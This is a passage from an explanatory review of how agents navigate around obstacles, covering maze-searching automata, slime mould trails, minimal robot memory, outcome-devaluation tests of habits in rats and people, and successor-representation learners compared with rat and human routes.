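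Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s, in an 88-page paper, that no finite automaton can search all such mazes. A machine with a hundred states cannot count past a hundred, so in a large enough maze it will confuse places that require different moves. This argument gives some feel for the difficulty but is far from a proof.

Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed in 1978 that adding two pebbles makes the task possible, if the automaton can drop them and pick them up again. Hoffmann (1981) proved in *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths* that one is not enough. In a maze of a million squares, a pebble can be in a million places, so its position stores about twenty bits of information. Two cooperating automata can also search every such maze, according to Ilcinkas, although no pair can explore every possible network of junctions.

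Another option is to give the automaton a counter. LaValle (2020), in *Algorithms for maze searching*, explains how Blum and Kozen's method then works. The robot keeps track of two things:

- its latitude, which is the number of steps it has taken north minus the number it has taken south;
- its right turns minus its left turns, from which it can tell which way it has gone round a loop.

A clockwise loop that does not cross itself contains four more right turns than left turns, and an anticlockwise loop contains four fewer. The robot needs only the remainder when this difference is divided by three, which is 1 for a clockwise loop (+4) and 2 for an anticlockwise one (−4). It can therefore keep the remainder in its fixed memory and use the counter only for the latitude.

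With these two quantities, a robot following the edge of an obstacle can identify the westernmost of the obstacle's southernmost corners. It then behaves as if a thin wall ran south from that corner to the nearest boundary. These imaginary walls join every obstacle to the outer wall, so a robot that follows walls and never crosses the imaginary ones passes along every boundary in a single closed loop. Added zigzags take it through the open squares in between. The robot will therefore find a goal anywhere in the maze, provided it can recognise the goal on arrival.

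The robot has no map at the end. In a maze of a million squares, storing the latitude takes at most 21 bits, while a map with one bit per square takes a million. LaValle remarks that Blum and Kozen were in effect the planner, since they found one plan that handles every maze. Their plan resembles the universal plans of the 1980s in this respect, but it reacts to a small summary of the past as well as to the latest observation.

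### A memory outside the body

The pebbles show that an agent can leave its memory in its surroundings. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that crawls in search of food, seems to do this too. It leaves a mat of non-living slime wherever it has been. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) first let slime moulds choose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with identical food at both ends. When one arm contained old slime, 39 of 40 took the clean one. When both arms contained it, the slime moulds still went ahead and showed no preference, so old slime does not simply stop them.

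The team then borrowed the U-shaped trap from robotics. They placed a U of dry acetate sheet on a dish of agar, between the slime mould and a well of sugar solution. Sugar spread through the agar beneath the sheet and drew the slime mould into the trap, but it could not crawl over the acetate. On clean agar, 23 of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On agar already covered with other slime moulds' slime, where a fresh trail did not stand out, only 8 of 24 did. Those on the coated agar also spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already explored.

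Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the trap to check whether the coating slowed the slime moulds down or hid the smell of the sugar. They found no significant difference in time, distance or speed between 13 slime moulds on clean agar and 16 on coated agar, and only one in each group failed to arrive. These groups were small, but the contrast with the trap experiment is large. The trail seems to matter mainly when heading for the goal is not enough to reach it.

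However, eight slime moulds escaped the trap and reached the sugar without a usable trail, so the trail is not essential. Some of a slime mould's memory is also inside its body. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* says that tubes in the body thicken near food, which may record the direction of the food.

The trail has the same function as the bit that freed the agent in the grid. It marks where the slime mould has been, and it can mislead the slime mould, as it did when the experimenters covered unexplored ground with slime. The only reason it isn't a representation as defined here is that it is not an inner state. So before inferring inner memory from an agent's success at a U-shaped wall, researchers need to check whether the agent leaves a trail.

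### The smallest memory for a given policy

These methods show that a small memory is enough, but not how small it could be. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to find the minimum. It models an agent's internals as an information transition system, which has a set of information states and an update function. Each information state is something the agent may retain from its past observations and actions. The update function determines the next state from the current one and the newest observation. A policy assigns an action to each information state. The framework grew out of an enactivist model of cognition, and it does not require the states to stand for anything.

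The most extravagant system stores the entire history. To get a smaller one, we can sort histories into groups and let the agent remember only which group it is in. This works if the grouping is sufficient, meaning that two histories in the same group always end up in the same group after the same new observation. If κ(*s*) is the group that history *s* belongs to, and *sy* is that history followed by observation *y*, the condition is:

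κ(*s*) = κ(*t*) implies κ(*sy*) = κ(*ty*), for all histories *s* and *t* and every observation *y*.

The maze robot's count of turns passes this test, because the old remainder and the latest turn determine the new remainder. An agent that remembers only whether it has made at least five right turns fails, because the answer is "no" after both two and four right turns, but one more right turn changes it to "yes" only in the second case.

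In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) proved that a system can carry out a given policy if and only if its grouping of histories is sufficient and never combines two histories for which the policy prescribes different actions. A smallest such system always exists, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

Their simplest navigation example has four cells:

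```
      [3] [4]
  [1] [2]
```

A robot starts in one of several numbered cells without knowing which, and has to reach cell 4. It can move right, move up or stop, and it stays where it is if a wall is in the way. A light comes on only in cell 4. The policy is to go right after the first dark reading, up after the second, right after the third, and to stop when the light comes on. From cell 1, the robot passes through cells 2 and 3 to cell 4. From cell 2, its first move fails and the next two take it to cell 4. From cell 3, it arrives in one move.

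No stimulus-response rule can do this. Cells 1, 2 and 3 are all dark, so a fixed rule must give the same action in each. A robot that always goes right gets stuck in cell 2, and one that always goes up gets stuck in cell 1 or 3.

The smallest system has six states. One applies before the first reading, three mark the first, second and third dark readings, one means the light is on, and the last is for readings that should be impossible. Each state corresponds to a set of cells where the robot might be. After one dark reading it could be in cell 1, 2 or 3, after two it must be in cell 2, and after three in cell 3. An observer could therefore treat the states as beliefs about position, although the robot has only six labels and a rule for moving between them.

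The robot goes right after both the first and the third dark readings, but the system keeps these two states separate because a dark reading after the first move means the robot should go up, while a dark reading after the third move cannot happen. If the robot didn't have to recognise impossible readings, it could merge the two states and alternate between right and up until the light came on, which would need only one bit of memory.

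The simpler robot can even do better. If both robots start in cell 1 and their wheels slip on the first move, the simpler one keeps alternating and reaches cell 4 after five moves. The robot with six states gets a fourth dark reading and enters the state for impossible readings, where it has no action to take. It has detected a surprise, which the alternating robot cannot do, but the additional memory is useful only if the robot can respond to what it detects.

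Sakcak and colleagues give the smallest memory needed to carry out one particular policy, and another policy for the same task might need less. Their result doesn't cover the memory needed to find a policy, and whoever wrote the one for the four cells knew how the cells were arranged.

Better sensors can replace memory altogether, but they must distinguish every two states that need different actions, as universal plans also required. Sakcak and colleagues proved that this is also enough, as long as the policy would work for a robot that always knew the state of the world. An arrow painted on the floor of each cell, showing which way to move, would meet the condition. The slime mould's trail partly meets it, since it makes a place feel different on the second visit.

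### What the robot can do without

Bug1 keeps two of the four things that may persist across an obstacle, the goal and a little memory of progress. It has no stored plan and no model for predicting where a wall runs. It stores the same few numbers whether an obstacle is 12 metres or 12 kilometres around, and it overwrites them at the next obstacle. An agent moving on a plane among stationary obstacles therefore needs far less than a map to be sure of reaching its goal.

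Taking the shortest route requires more memory. Sakcak and colleagues consider a robot in a room without free-standing obstacles. Its sensor detects gaps, which are directions where the distance to the wall suddenly jumps because a corner hides part of the room, and reports their order around the robot. They show that the robot needs memory as well as this sensor to take shortest routes. The smallest memory that lets it take the shortest route to any corner is a tree that records how the gaps lead to one another, which the robot must first build by exploring. The tree contains part of the network of shortest paths, so it is much closer to a map.

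A map also helps when the robot repeats a trip. With a distance of 10 and an obstacle of perimeter 12, Bug1 may walk 28 every time, because it stores nothing about the obstacle's shape. A robot that stored the outline on its first trip could take the shorter way round on later trips and walk at most 16.

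## How do experiments tell a habit from an action guided by its expected outcome?

Psychologists can't look up what a rat stores, as a robot's designers can with a robot, so they have to infer from its behaviour whether it has information about what its actions lead to. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one. Or the pellets may have gradually strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, in which case the rat follows a stimulus-response rule and its pressing is a habit. The rat presses in both cases as long as nothing changes.

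Outcome devaluation separates the two explanations by making the food worthless to the rat:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for a food.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the food and the experimenter then makes it ill, usually by injecting lithium chloride, until it avoids the food. (Some experimenters let the rat eat its fill instead.)
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

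A rat that presses the lever out of habit should press as often as before, because the link between the lever and pressing hasn't changed. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should press less. It has never pressed the lever and received a food it disliked, so it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is disgusting.

### Why the test has to run without food

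If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would soon find out that pressing now leads to something nasty. That experience could weaken even a stimulus-response link, so a drop in pressing would no longer show that the rat had expected anything. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats while no pellets came. They pressed less than the controls once pressing delivered pellets again, so the second test alone would not have revealed the habit.

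A rat might also press less because illness has made it sluggish or wary of the whole apparatus. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving hungry rats two foods, one that they earned by pressing and one that came regardless of what they did. Illness then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food, so both groups had been ill and disliked a food they had eaten during the experiment. In the test without food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

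Adams and Dickinson did this twice. In the first experiment, the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the second, the foods alternated within each session. This alternation makes it hard to argue that the test chamber simply reminded the rats of a bad food. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Experimenters can also make an outcome more attractive. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salty solution. When the rats were later short of salt, those that had earned the salty solution pressed more, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had stored something about the solution's saltiness when it was of no use to them. Sluggishness cannot explain the extra pressing.

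A rat that passes these tests has a representation of the outcome in the sense used here. That representation is wrong during the test, because the rat adjusts its pressing based on a food the lever no longer delivers.

### Two criteria

According to Dolan and Dayan's summary, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called an action "goal-directed" only if it reflects knowledge of how it relates to its consequences and the agent wants the outcome at the moment of choice. This is narrower than the sense used so far, so "outcome-guided" is a better name here.

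An agent can fail either criterion on its own. A rat may not know that pressing produces pellets, or it may know this but press without checking whether it still wants any. Devaluation reduces pressing only if the rat meets both criteria, so a rat that keeps pressing has failed at least one, but the test does not show which.

Contingency degradation tests the first criterion. The food stays as attractive as before, but pressing no longer affects how much of it the rat gets. Suppose the rat gets a pellet in one out of every twenty seconds in which it presses, and never in a second without a press. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that one in twenty of the seconds without a press also brings a pellet. Presses are still followed by food as often as before, so it isn't obvious why a link strengthened by food would weaken. A rat that knows what pressing achieves should press less, because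 it would get just as much food by doing nothing. However, food arrives throughout the procedure, so the rat may also press less because it is busy eating.

### When actions become habits

In rats, practice usually turns outcome-guided actions into habits. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), normal rats adjusted to a change in the reward's value after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a region in the front of the brain, did not adjust even after limited training. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex adjusted however long they had trained. The two kinds of control therefore seem to depend on partly different circuits.

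The amount of training alone is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), a review of one laboratory's work, reports that rats that could press at any time developed a habit after earning about 360 pellets. Other rats could earn pellets only while a thirty-second tone was on, and their pressing was still guided by its outcome after 66 sessions and about 1,054 pellets. These rats had earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. When Bouton's team arranged for every tone to include at least one pellet, a habit developed.

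Bouton proposes that habits form because animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the chamber, rats developed a habit even if only half of the signals led to food, so predictability cannot fully explain why habits form.

Another explanation is that habits form when pressing faster doesn't bring in much more food. This is typical of interval schedules, where a press produces food only after some time has passed since the last reward. On ratio schedules, reward depends on the number of presses, so a faster rat earns more. Consistent with this explanation, *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats on ratio schedules stayed outcome-guided and seemed to become more so with practice. However, when Garr, Bushra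 and colleagues varied how closely reward rate followed press rate on interval schedules, their rats remained outcome-guided regardless.

When an action becomes a habit, the animal does not seem to lose what it knows about the outcome. Bouton reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habit outcome-guided again. The rat must therefore have kept the information while it was pressing out of habit, without using it to guide its actions. An obstacle might have the same effect because it is also unexpected, but these experiments did not test that.

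### An outcome that the animal still wants

A rat may also keep pressing because it hasn't yet learned that the food is bad. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking a sucrose solution. The rats pressed less for sucrose only if they had tasted it again before the test. Apparently, the illness made sucrose taste unpleasant, but the rats had to experience this before it affected their pressing. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less after a single illness even without a second taste.

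Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, and in a final session the sequence earned sucrose. They injected half of the rats with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which put them off the sucrose, and the others six hours later, when it no longer had that effect. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

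A second experiment showed that the first action, which had looked like a habit, was sensitive to what the rats had learned about the sucrose by tasting it. All the rats became ill straight after training, and then half of them tasted sucrose again while the others were given water. In the test, the rats that had tasted sucrose performed the first action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that separate processes control the two actions. If they are right, we can't infer how an animal controls one step from how it controls the other, even in a sequence of two steps.

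### The search for human habits

Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, had them eat one until they no longer wanted it, then let them press again. The fifteen people who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack, while the sixteen who had trained for one day cut back. For years, this was the only published experiment to show that practice produces habits in people as it does in rats.

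de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to show the same effect. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and counted how often the students still pressed the pedal for that side. The second attempt replaced the shocks with a loud noise. The third used a task in which people are told that some outcomes have lost their value, and the last two repeated the experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

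These failures also affect how we should interpret studies of patients. A devaluation test shows only the balance between habit and guidance by the expected outcome, so poor adjustment after devaluation could equally come from strong habits or weak outcome guidance. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder adjust less than others, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour weak outcome guidance.

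Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of extra training. But most of their participants had not adjusted to devaluation at all. The teams concluded that the task produces habits within a single day, so training for three days could not make a further difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest a simpler explanation: many participants still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. To rule this out, the researchers had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth money. A message then told the students that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

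Again, the amount of training made no difference to how much people adjusted on average. This time, 71 of the 107 people clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Those 36 were 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days. We would expect the opposite if the task produced habits. A few of the 36 were misclassified. They never pressed for the devalued picture in the test, but they had pressed so little beforehand that their change looked small.

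People who found the devalued picture less unpleasant also tended to change their behaviour less, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern in the two earlier teams' data, with correlations of about 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so poor devaluation probably explains only some of the habit-like pressing. The experiment also had no comparison group that worked for snacks, so more people may have adjusted because of some other difference between money and food rather than the better devaluation. Still, it would be a mistake to call someone's pressing a habit without checking whether that person still wants what it earns.

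People seem to form habits, but a test that gives them enough time to prepare each response can hide this. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which response went with each of four stimuli, some in one session and others over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct responses for two of the stimuli. People who had practised for longer gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. A person can therefore have a habit and also know the new correct response, and the time available helps determine which of the two controls the action.

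### What three learners store

Even a perfect devaluation test cannot show how an agent would deal with an obstacle, because devaluation changes the value of an outcome, while an obstacle usually changes what an action leads to. An agent may be able to cope with one of these changes, both or neither, depending on what it has stored.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action, which is the total reward it has learned to expect after taking that action. A model-based learner calculates these values when it has to choose, using its transition model (what each action leads to) and the reward in each place.

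The successor representation lies in between. It is a table of how often each later state is expected to follow each present state. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, each entry is the sum of expected future visits to a state, with later visits given less weight by a discount factor γ. If γ = 0.9, a visit one step ahead counts as 0.9 and a visit two steps ahead counts as 0.81.

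To derive the table, let *T* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's current policy, and let *R* be the list of rewards in each state. The value of a state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …

*Reward Bases* shows that we can take out *R* as a common factor and call the remaining sum *M*:

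V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR, where M = (I − γT)^(-1)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which counts the present state as one visit. The last step is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + *x* + *x*² + … equals 1/(1 − *x*) when *x* is between −1 and 1. A learner that stores *M* and *R* can find every value with one multiplication, without tracing any route. It can learn *M* directly, so it does not have to store *T*. After each move from one state to another, it adjusts the first state's row of *M* to fit the second's.

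### Swapping the rewards, then the passages

Suppose an agent must choose between two halls. Each hall leads to a room, and each room leads to a box, where the trip ends.

```
west hall -> room A -> red box  (10 coins)
east hall -> room B -> blue box (2 coins)
```

After enough practice, the rows of *M* for the two halls are:

| From | This hall | Room A | Room B | Red box | Blue box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
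| West hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| East hall | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

Only the boxes contain coins, so the west hall is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the east hall is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The model-free learner has stored these two values. The model-based learner calculates them by following the arrows to each box and multiplying its coins by 0.9 twice. All three learners go west.

Now the experimenter swaps the contents of the boxes. The agent then starts in room A and next in room B, rather than in a hall, and walks to the box each time. It learns that the red box now holds 2 coins and the blue box 10. Back at the start, it should go east.

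The model-free learner has lowered its value for going on from room A and raised its value for going on from room B. But it has not walked from a hall into a room since the swap, so its values are still 8.1 for the west hall and 1.62 for the east hall, and it goes west. The learner with the successor representation multiplies its old table by the new rewards. This gives 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for the west hall and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the east hall, so it goes east. The model-based learner gets the same values by following the arrows.

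The second test restores the original arrangement and then swaps the passages. Room A now leads to the blue box with 2 coins, and room B leads to the red box with 10. The agent again learns this by starting in the rooms, and it should again go east. This time, the learner with the successor representation updates its rows for the rooms, but its row for the west hall still has 0.81 under the red box. It therefore values the west hall at 8.1 and wrongly goes west.

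| Learner | Choice after the reward swap | Choice after the passage swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | West (8.1 against 1.62) | West (8.1 against 1.62) |
| Successor representation | East (1.62 against 8.1) | West (8.1 against 1.62) |
| Model-based | East (1.62 against 8.1) | East (1.62 against 8.1) |

This error can last. Further trips through the west hall lower that hall's value towards 1.62, which is also what the learner still expects from the east hall. The learner has to try the east hall as well to find out that it has improved. It could avoid the error by also storing *T* and recomputing *M* after each change, but it would then rely on a transition model.

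The reward swap is a form of devaluation, and the successor-representation learner handles it as easily as the model-based learner does. But if the successor-representation learner discovered from inside room A that the passage to the red box was blocked, it would still value the west hall at 8.1. An animal could therefore pass a devaluation test and still set off towards a passage it has found blocked.

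### Do people rely on stored predictions?

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people with the same two kinds of swap. In their first experiment, 58 people played twenty short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture was better. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards. In some games the rewards were swapped, in others the final pictures were swapped, and in the rest nothing changed. Finally, they rated the starting pictures again.

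People changed their ratings more after the reward swap than after the picture swap. This is evidence against a purely model-free learner, which should not respond to either swap, and against a purely model-based one, which should respond equally to both. But people changed their ratings more after the picture swap than in games where nothing changed, which the successor representation alone cannot explain. A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step computation fits the results best. People also took longer to answer after the picture swap, as expected if they computed more when their stored predictions were out of date. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle and again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed connections between rooms.

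Perhaps people are slower to learn new connections than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of a model-based learner whose estimates move 90 per cent of the way to a new reward each time, but only 30 per cent of the way to a new transition. With these rates in the example above, one visit to each room would be enough to send the learner east after the reward swap. After the passage swap, it would still value the west hall at about 6.2 and the east hall at about 3.6, and would go west. Its choices in both cases would match those of a learner with a successor representation.

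Momennejad and colleagues found no sign that people took longer to learn the swapped pictures than the swapped rewards. They also added a condition to the castle experiment. Only the rewards changed in this condition, but the change altered which choice was best in a later room. The successor representation also fails in this condition, because its predictions depend on the choices the agent used to make.

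Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, built a whole task on this idea. A hundred people repeatedly chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there, each of which had some hidden chance of carrying treasure. The chances changed every so often. After a congruent change, the better boat on each island was still the better one, although the better island was different. After an incongruent change, the other boat on each island became the better one. The table shows which island each method would choose, for someone who always took the better boat before the change and has since learned the new chances:

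| | Boats on island A | Boats on island B | Stored predictions | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.325, 0.675 | A | A |
| Congruent change | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.15, 0.85 | B | B |
| Incongruent change | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.85, 0.15 | A | B |

In the last row, the stored predictions still lead to the second boat on each island, which gives 0.325 for island A and 0.15 for island B, so A looks better. The step-by-step model uses the best boat on each island, which gives 0.675 for A and 0.85 for B, so B correctly comes out ahead.

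Between these choices, one of the boats would visit the participant's starting island and reveal whether it had treasure. A model-free learner can't use this to choose an island, because it hasn't travelled to an island. People did use it, in ways that pointed to both of the other methods. A boat's treasure affected their next choice of island more if the other boat on its island had recently been empty, which makes sense for someone looking for the best boat on each island. It also had more effect if they had taken that boat on their last visit to its island, as stored predictions would imply.

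Kahn and Daw then estimated how much weight people gave to stored predictions relative to step-by-step computation. The weight was about 0.60 after congruent changes and 0.34 after incongruent ones. It was higher after congruent changes for 93 of the 100 participants, but these individual estimates are not independent because the statistical model pulls them towards the group's average. People seem to save effort by using stored predictions while these are reliable, and to compute more when they become unreliable. Kahn and Daw suggest that people might notice the need to switch when they reach a boat they had not predicted, but the experiment did not isolate that signal.

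This kind of switch would help someone who meets an obstacle, since a closed road makes many stored predictions wrong at once. However, the islands and boats in this task never moved, and every route stayed open. People only had to realise that their usual boats were no longer the best, whereas someone at a closed road also has to work out which places they can still reach.

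## What do animals and people do when a known route is blocked?

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats a closed road of this kind. Their maze had three paths from the start to the food:

```
            food
             |
             +---------+
             |         |
             B         |
             |         |
     +-------+         |
     |       |         |
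     |       A         |
   path 2  path 1    path 3
     |       |         |
     +-------+---------+
             |
           start
```

Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared a stretch that contained point B, and path 3 joined them beyond B. Rats that knew the maze preferred path 1. A block at A closed only path 1, and the rats learned to go back and take path 2. A block at B closed both path 1 and path 2, so only path 3 still led to the food.

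When rats ran up path 1, met the block at B for the first time and returned to the fork, they generally took path 3, as they should if they knew that path 2 led into the blocked stretch. Rats that had learned only an order of preference should have tried path 2, which had always worked when path 1 was closed. Tolman later argued that rats like these had a "cognitive map", a flexible inner representation of how places are related.

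The habit of taking path 2 had plenty of time to form. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) simulated the experiment with 12 trials on the first day and 156 over the next thirteen days with the block at A. The block at B first appeared on day 15.

### Hull's reply

Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist of the time, accepted the result but thought that habits could explain it. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he defined a family of habits as a group of action sequences that start from the same stimulus and end in the same reaction. For example, someone who comes to a pool on a footpath can go round it on the left or the right. The habits in a family compete, and those that take shorter routes are usually stronger because food strengthens an action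 more the sooner it follows.

Hull also needed to explain how an experience on one path could affect another. He proposed that small parts of the reaction to food, such as salivation, gradually occur earlier on the route, until they occur at the start. These reactions produce bodily sensations, which become a stimulus for the first steps of every path that has led to food. Places along the route can act as subgoals and link habits in the same way. In Tolman and Honzik's maze, the stretch containing B would be a subgoal for paths 1 and 2. Hull argued that a block there inhibits the tendency to take path 1, and that this inhibition transfers to path 2.

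For example, suppose the rat's tendencies to take the three paths have strengths of 8, 6 and 4. If a block at A weakens the tendency to take path 1 by 5, the strengths become 3, 6 and 4, and the rat takes path 2. If a block at B weakens path 1 by 5 and path 2 by 3, they become 3, 3 and 4, and the rat takes path 3. But if the block at B weakened path 2 by only 1, the rat would take path 2 and meet the block again. Hull did calculations like these for other mazes but gave no figures for this one, so his theory could explain the result but didn't clearly predict it.

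In Hull's account, rats also do more than follow stimulus-response rules in the sense used here. The early salivation is an inner state that depends on the expected food, occurs when no food is present, and can be wrong if the food box is empty. Hull called such reactions the physical substance of "directive ideas". His and Tolman's explanations both require the rat to retain something that connects path 1 with path 2. The two men disagreed about whether it was a set of linked habits or a layout from which the rat could work out a route.

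Many observations can be explained by either habits or maps. Hull discussed an experiment in which three dogs learned to open a box of food by lifting a latch, and the experimenter then turned the box so that the door was on another side. The sighted dog took the direct way to the door after seven trials, but the two that had been blind since their first days still took the long way round after more than forty. Hull attributed the difference to a better family of habits, which the sighted dog had built up by moving about freely, but Tolman could have attributed it to a better map.

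Testing rats with a sudden noise might distinguish the two theories. Hull believed that a disturbance can temporarily lift an inhibition, so he expected a rat that had learned to avoid a blind alley to enter it again after hearing a buzzer. By the same reasoning, some rats that have found B blocked should return to path 2 if a buzzer sounds at the fork. A rat using a map would have no reason to do that, although it might make mistakes if startled.

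### Doubts about the map

Tolman's best-known evidence for cognitive maps came from another maze with a blocked route, the Sunburst maze of 1946. Rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and offered eighteen new paths that spread out like the rays of the sun. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that led almost directly to where the food had been, more than took any other.

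Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects took the short cut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they favoured paths next to the original route, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. Tolman's own rats all tried the blocked path first, and the average rat took three and a half minutes to make a final choice. A lamp behind the food may have helped them, but few later experiments found that animals simply headed for the lamp.

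Short cuts matter because the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel made them the behavioural test for a cognitive map. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, argued that experimenters had never ruled out simpler explanations for short cuts, such as an animal keeping track of its own movements or recognising a familiar landmark from a new angle. He also complained that researchers used the term "cognitive map" in contradictory ways, and recommended that they stop using it. Wang and Spelke (2002), in *Human spatial representation*, argued that animals and people navigate mainly by momentary representations centred on themselves, rather than by a lasting map of the world.

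These doubts apply less to the three-path maze. Rats there had already walked along every path, so to choose path 3 they only needed to know which stretches were connected, not distances or directions. In the simulation by Martinet and colleagues, a network learns these connections as the simulated rat explores. To plan a route, the network sends a signal backwards from the food through the connections, and the signal weakens at every step. The simulated rat moves in the direction from which the strongest signal arrives. If the connection at B is cut, the signal can reach the fork only along path 3. This is a world model, but a much simpler one than a map that could produce short cuts across unexplored ground.

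### Twenty-five layouts

*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the whole routes that rats and people took as obstacles kept changing, rather than the single choice in a simple maze that Tolman and Hull argued over. The "Tartarus maze" was a square platform of ten by ten removable sections. Nine rats walked on a real platform and received chocolate milk if they waited for five seconds at the right place. Eighteen people searched a virtual version through a headset for a hidden gold star that earned them money. The goal stayed in the same place throughout, and a large black cue on the wall helped the rats and people keep their bearings.

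After training on the complete platform, the rats and people faced 25 layouts in turn, each with different sections missing. They had ten trials per layout, starting from a different point each time, with 45 seconds per trial to reach the goal. The gaps blocked the direct route and sometimes created dead ends, so a successful route could at first lead away from the goal.

People usually did better than rats, which outperformed them in only three layouts. Both species improved over the ten trials, and both reached the goal on the first trial of many new layouts. Rats and people also tended to visit the same parts of the maze (correlation 0.67).

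De Cothi and colleagues ran three simulated learners on the same layouts:

- The model-free learner kept trying moves that had worked before. When a gap cut off its usual route, it often stayed in the same area until time ran out. It reached the goal less often as the trials went on, probably because later starting points required longer routes.
- The model-based learner reached the goal most often. It sometimes chose badly at first because its model still described the old layout, and it had to explore before it could plan well.
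- The learner with a successor representation, the stored table of expected future visits, began with errors like those of the model-free learner. It then corrected its table and avoided the dead ends after a few trials.

The successor representation failed in the earlier two-hall example because the agent discovered the swapped passages only from inside the rooms. But in the Tartarus maze, the learner kept walking through the changed areas and corrected its predictions as it went.

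To find out which learner was most like the rats and people, the researchers moved each learner along the routes the rats and people had taken. At every step, they calculated how likely the learner was to make the same move. If a learner's probabilities for three successive moves are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, its probability for the whole route is 0.15. If another learner's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, its probability for the route is 0.08, so the first learner fits better. The successor representation fitted best in 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. The model-free learner fitted worst overall.

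These percentages count the trials in which one learner did better than two others, so they don't mean that stored predictions explained 70 per cent of what people did. A fourth learner might have done better. De Cothi and colleagues also point out that their learners valued only short routes, whereas a rat may care about avoiding exposed places or finding somewhere safe to groom.

However, other comparisons led to similar conclusions. When the learners chose their own routes, the successor representation's routes were the closest overall to those of both species. People's routes were closer to the model-based learner's in the first five trials on a layout, then became more like the successor representation's. People may have planned while a layout was new and then relied on stored predictions, which take less computation, much as Kahn and Daw's participants seemed to do with the islands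 and boats. But the later trials also needed longer routes, so people's routes might have changed because planning was harder rather than because the layout was more familiar.

### Neither a rule nor a full map

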